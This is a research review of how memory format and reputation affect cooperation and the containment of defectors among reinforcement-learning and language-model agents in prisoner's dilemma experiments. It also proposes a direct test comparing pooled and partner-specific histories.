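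After training, Leibo and colleagues placed the agents with unfamiliar programs. In one scenario, six trained agents met two unconditional cooperators. The six would do best by exploiting the newcomers and cooperating among themselves, which requires telling the two groups apart. In another scenario, which comes close to a direct test of containment, the newcomers were defectors, and the six would do best by avoiding them and cooperating with each other.

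Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods in two versions. Selfish agents learned from their own rewards, and "prosocial" agents from the average reward of the group. The ranges cover the average returns for the three methods:

| Scenario | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Eight agents that trained together | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 |
| Six agents and two unconditional cooperators | 10.7–10.8 | 11.9–13.8 |
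| Six agents and two defectors | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 |
| One agent among seven programs that turn on everyone after two defections | 33.3–52.3 | 7.5–10.1 |
| The same, but after one defection | 24.1–32.9 | 7.9–9.1 |

Replacing the two cooperators with defectors lowered the prosocial agents' returns by 45% to 55%. If all pairs had met equally often, an agent that cooperated with everyone would have lost only two-sevenths (29%) of its return. Either the defectors took part in more than their share of encounters, or the six agents also cooperated less with each other. Leibo and colleagues did not report cooperation for each pair, so it is unclear which happened.

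The selfish agents lost less, but they cooperated less to begin with. Their returns when playing among themselves were about a third of the prosocial agents', which is roughly the ratio of the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

The benchmark's scoring hides this. Leibo and colleagues scaled each scenario's scores between the returns of the worst and best agents they tested. In the scenario with two defectors, the best was a selfish agent trained directly on that scenario, and it earned 7.8. A return of 7.4 therefore scores about 0.95 out of 1, although agents that cooperated among themselves earned around 20 when there were no defectors. A high score in this scenario does not mean the agents contained the defectors.

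In the last two scenarios, the programs followed the contagious strategy or a slightly more patient version, and all of them soon defected. Selfish visitors still earned several times as much as prosocial ones, so this collapse did not make exploitation unprofitable. The selfish visitors earned 28% to 37% less when the programs reacted to the first defection.

Researchers still use Melting Pot, but newer scores are not always better evidence of social ability. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen scenarios, using each entry's results to estimate abilities such as reciprocity and forgiveness. Higher-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that did not require these abilities, while some lower-scoring entries rated higher on reciprocity. The winning entry used hand-written rules for particular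 games.

The contest's design also made it impossible to measure some of the abilities most relevant to containment. The organizers marked the same scenarios as requiring partner choice and ostracism, and all of these scenarios also involved time pressure, so Tešić and colleagues kept only time pressure in their analysis. An entry that did well in these scenarios might have been good at avoiding defectors or only good at acting quickly.

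## Language-model agents that carry their memory in the prompt

Agents in Melting Pot had to learn during training how to keep track of who had defected. A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and the experimenter can write a record of who defected into its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. In each round, a program fills the prompt with the rules, the payoffs and any record of earlier rounds, and the model replies with a move.

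The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed during play, so Charlie cannot gradually lower Bob's estimate of what cooperation is worth, as he could if Bob were a Q-learner. He can change how Bob treats Alice only through the text in Bob's prompt. If the prompt contains no history, Bob follows a fixed rule with some randomness, and Charlie cannot affect his choices.

A model with fixed weights can still adapt, because its answers change as the history in its prompt grows. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Weis and colleagues describe it as a fast learning algorithm that runs within a single game.

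The model also has expectations from its training text, which may include discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so experimenters try to keep it from recognizing the game. For example, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) calls the two actions GREEN and BROWN.

### One history in two formats

Suppose Bob has played two rounds with Alice and two with Charlie, and now meets Alice again. An invented prompt could give him this history as a pooled log:

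```
Round 1: you chose C, your partner chose C.
Round 2: you chose C, your partner chose D.
Round 3: you chose C, your partner chose C.
Round 4: you chose D, your partner chose D.
Round 5: choose C or D.
```

It could also keep one file per partner:

```
Alice    Round 1: you chose C, Alice chose C.
         Round 3: you chose C, Alice chose C.
Charlie  Round 2: you chose C, Charlie chose D.
         Round 4: you chose D, Charlie chose D.
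Round 5: your partner is Alice. Choose C or D.
```

Bob's memory is partner-specific with the files but pooled with the log, so with the log, Charlie's last defection can affect how Bob treats Alice, as it can under crosstalk.

Adding names to the log would give Bob the same information as the files, but he would have to find the right lines himself. With 16 agents matched at random, only about one line in 15 would concern his current partner. The other levels of information are just as easy to write. "Your partner is Alice" without any history is an identity label, and "Alice cooperated with Dave in round 4" is an entry in a public record.

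How much the same text tells an agent about a particular partner also depends on how agents are matched. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), each line of the history gives the round, both choices and the payoff, but no name. With a fixed partner, this list is a record of that partner's behavior, but if partners changed every round, it would combine the choices of different partners without identifying them.

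In an early population experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes paired agents at random as donor and recipient. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The donor's prompt included the recipient's name and information about its reputation from a public record.

### Whether the model uses its record

A record of Charlie's behavior protects Bob only if the model acts on it. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five small open models. Two were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions, and three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models played 30-round games, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against generous or extortionate programs.

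The models responded very differently to exploitation. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, was 93 percentage points less likely to cooperate after its opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after being exploited. An agent that responds like Llama would keep cooperating with Charlie even if its prompt clearly recorded his defections.

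Like a stateless learner, Qwen sometimes defected because it ignored how its own move would affect the opponent's later moves. In its written reasoning, it assumed that the opponent would cooperate with a fixed probability p, compared expected payoffs of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and chose to defect. After Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous and with extortionate opponents rose from 53 to 80 points.

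### Pooled memory in groups of five

Jung and colleagues also built societies of five agents that all ran on the same model. In each episode, every pair played a ten-round match. An agent saw the moves of its current match and a record of earlier episodes without names, so it could track its partner's behavior during a match but could not link that partner to anything from before the match.

In some societies, Jung and colleagues told two of the five agents to keep cooperating and to forgive defections, to see whether the other three would cooperate more. Compared with agents in societies that had no such cooperators, the other three cooperated about 9 percentage points more if they were reasoning models and 10 points less if they were instruction-tuned. The effect ranged from a gain of 14 points for Qwen to a loss of 12 for Llama.

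These averages do not show whether cooperation spread from one pair to another. Two of each ordinary agent's four partners were the forgiving agents, so the ordinary agents' average would rise by 9 points if they cooperated 18 points more with those two and treated each other as before. The experiment had no committed defector and no version with named partners, so it did not test containment.

### One history per neighbour

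*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) gave agents a separate history for each opponent. The study placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space, where each played with everyone within a certain distance. At each step, an agent chose a move in the game and could also change its position. The payoffs were 2, 1, −1 and −2, divided by a factor that grew with distance. Adding 2 to each gives the familiar 4, 3, 1 and 0, but in this version mutual defection had a negative payoff, so it was worse than having no neighbours.

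The prompt showed between zero and three past encounters with each neighbour. In the main experiment, agents also had randomly assigned scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

| Past encounters shown per neighbour | Cooperation, with personality scores | Cooperation, without scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

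Partner-specific memory seems to have destroyed cooperation here, but an agent had to choose the same action towards all its neighbours, so it could not punish one alone. Hishiki and colleagues give an example of how this spreads defection. An agent with a high neuroticism score has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour. It decides to keep away from the defector and to defect from now on, then moves closer to the cooperator.

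The prompt always showed what each neighbour was currently doing, even to agents with no history. The experiment therefore compares agents given only this public record with agents given the same record plus private histories. Hishiki and colleagues measured average cooperation, but not defection against neighbours who had always cooperated.

They attribute the decline to how the model interprets its memories. A program scored the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' written reasons, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from +0.60 with no history to −0.24 with a history of three encounters. It also fell during the first 30 steps, before the populations had settled into cooperation or defection, so the change in tone was not just a reaction to the final outcome.

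A longer visible history can lower cooperation even when defection cannot spread to anyone else. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had two or three copies of a model play the same opponents repeatedly and varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds. According to its subtitle, expanded recall erodes cooperative intent. Some of the decline that Hishiki and colleagues observed may therefore have started within pairs.

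### Written impressions of each partner

An agent can also store a judgement of each partner instead of a list of moves. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that did this with a system called RepuNet. After an encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner, gave it a score, and decided whether to stay connected for future games. It revised the description when they met again. Agents could also gossip about others, and each kept a description of its own reputation.

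Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts described ten of them as self-interested and ten as altruistic. Ren and colleagues removed parts of the system and averaged cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs:

| Version | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93% |
| No gossip | 90% |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% |
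| Neither | 9% |

Without gossip, agents judged others only by their own encounters, which is close to partner-specific memory, and they did almost as well as agents with the full system. But the rise from 9% to 90% is not due only to remembering partners. Agents with neither gossip nor the reputation component still had a general memory of what they had perceived, and the reputation component also let agents judge their own standing and gave them a basis for choosing partners.

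The self-interested agents were not committed defectors either. If all ten had always defected and had played as many games as the others, the cooperation rate could not have exceeded 50%. The rate was higher, so most of them must have started to cooperate or else played few games. Ren and colleagues show that agents with low reputations became isolated in some runs, but the cooperation rates they report cover all games together.

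Gossip may have added little because it was too positive to supply the negative reports that a shared blacklist needs. In another scenario, about a voluntary programme to save energy, roughly 90% of the gossip was positive.

### Populations with defectors

A model that defects among copies of itself may cooperate when grouped with other models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents with anonymous labels contributed tokens to a group. Qwen agents defected completely among themselves, but a single Qwen agent among four Claude agents cooperated 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds. The paper calls this defector "containable", but in that group it had switched to cooperating, so there was almost no defection to contain.

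*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing containment. Its agents played a donation game, in which a donor gives up some payoff so that a recipient gains more, and no two agents met more than once. In one version, agents knew only their own experience. In another, the recipient also sent everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

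Agents with only their own experience to go on cooperated in 36% of cases when they ran on GPT-4o mini and in 8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while those on DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never cooperated. Gossip raised cooperation. The other agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors and continued to cooperate among themselves.

This is evidence that a shared record can contain defectors, but it doesn't test private memory of partners. No agent met the same partner twice, so an agent's own record of a partner could never help it. Its experience could influence its later decisions only as pooled memory. Zhu and colleagues also describe the outcome for the community as a whole, not for each pair.

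### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares agents with and without partner-specific memory in a population that contains a committed defector. A direct test could randomly pair 15 agents running on the same model with each other and with a scripted defector. In one version, the agents would receive a pooled log; in another, the same entries sorted into a named file for each partner; and in a third, no history. Each version would also need a comparison run with another model agent in place of the defector.

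The model would have to cooperate in the run without the defector, and it might not. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all six recent models they tested consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. Repetition made the models more cooperative, but far less so when their co-players varied.

Because the memory is text, an experimenter could also edit it to test a single decision. Starting with a prompt in which Bob is about to play Alice, the experimenter would change only Charlie's past moves from D to C, then ask the model for a move many times with each version. If Bob cooperates with Alice more often after the change, Charlie's defections were affecting how Bob treated her. Repeating the test with the log and the files would show whether sorting the history by partner reduces the effect.
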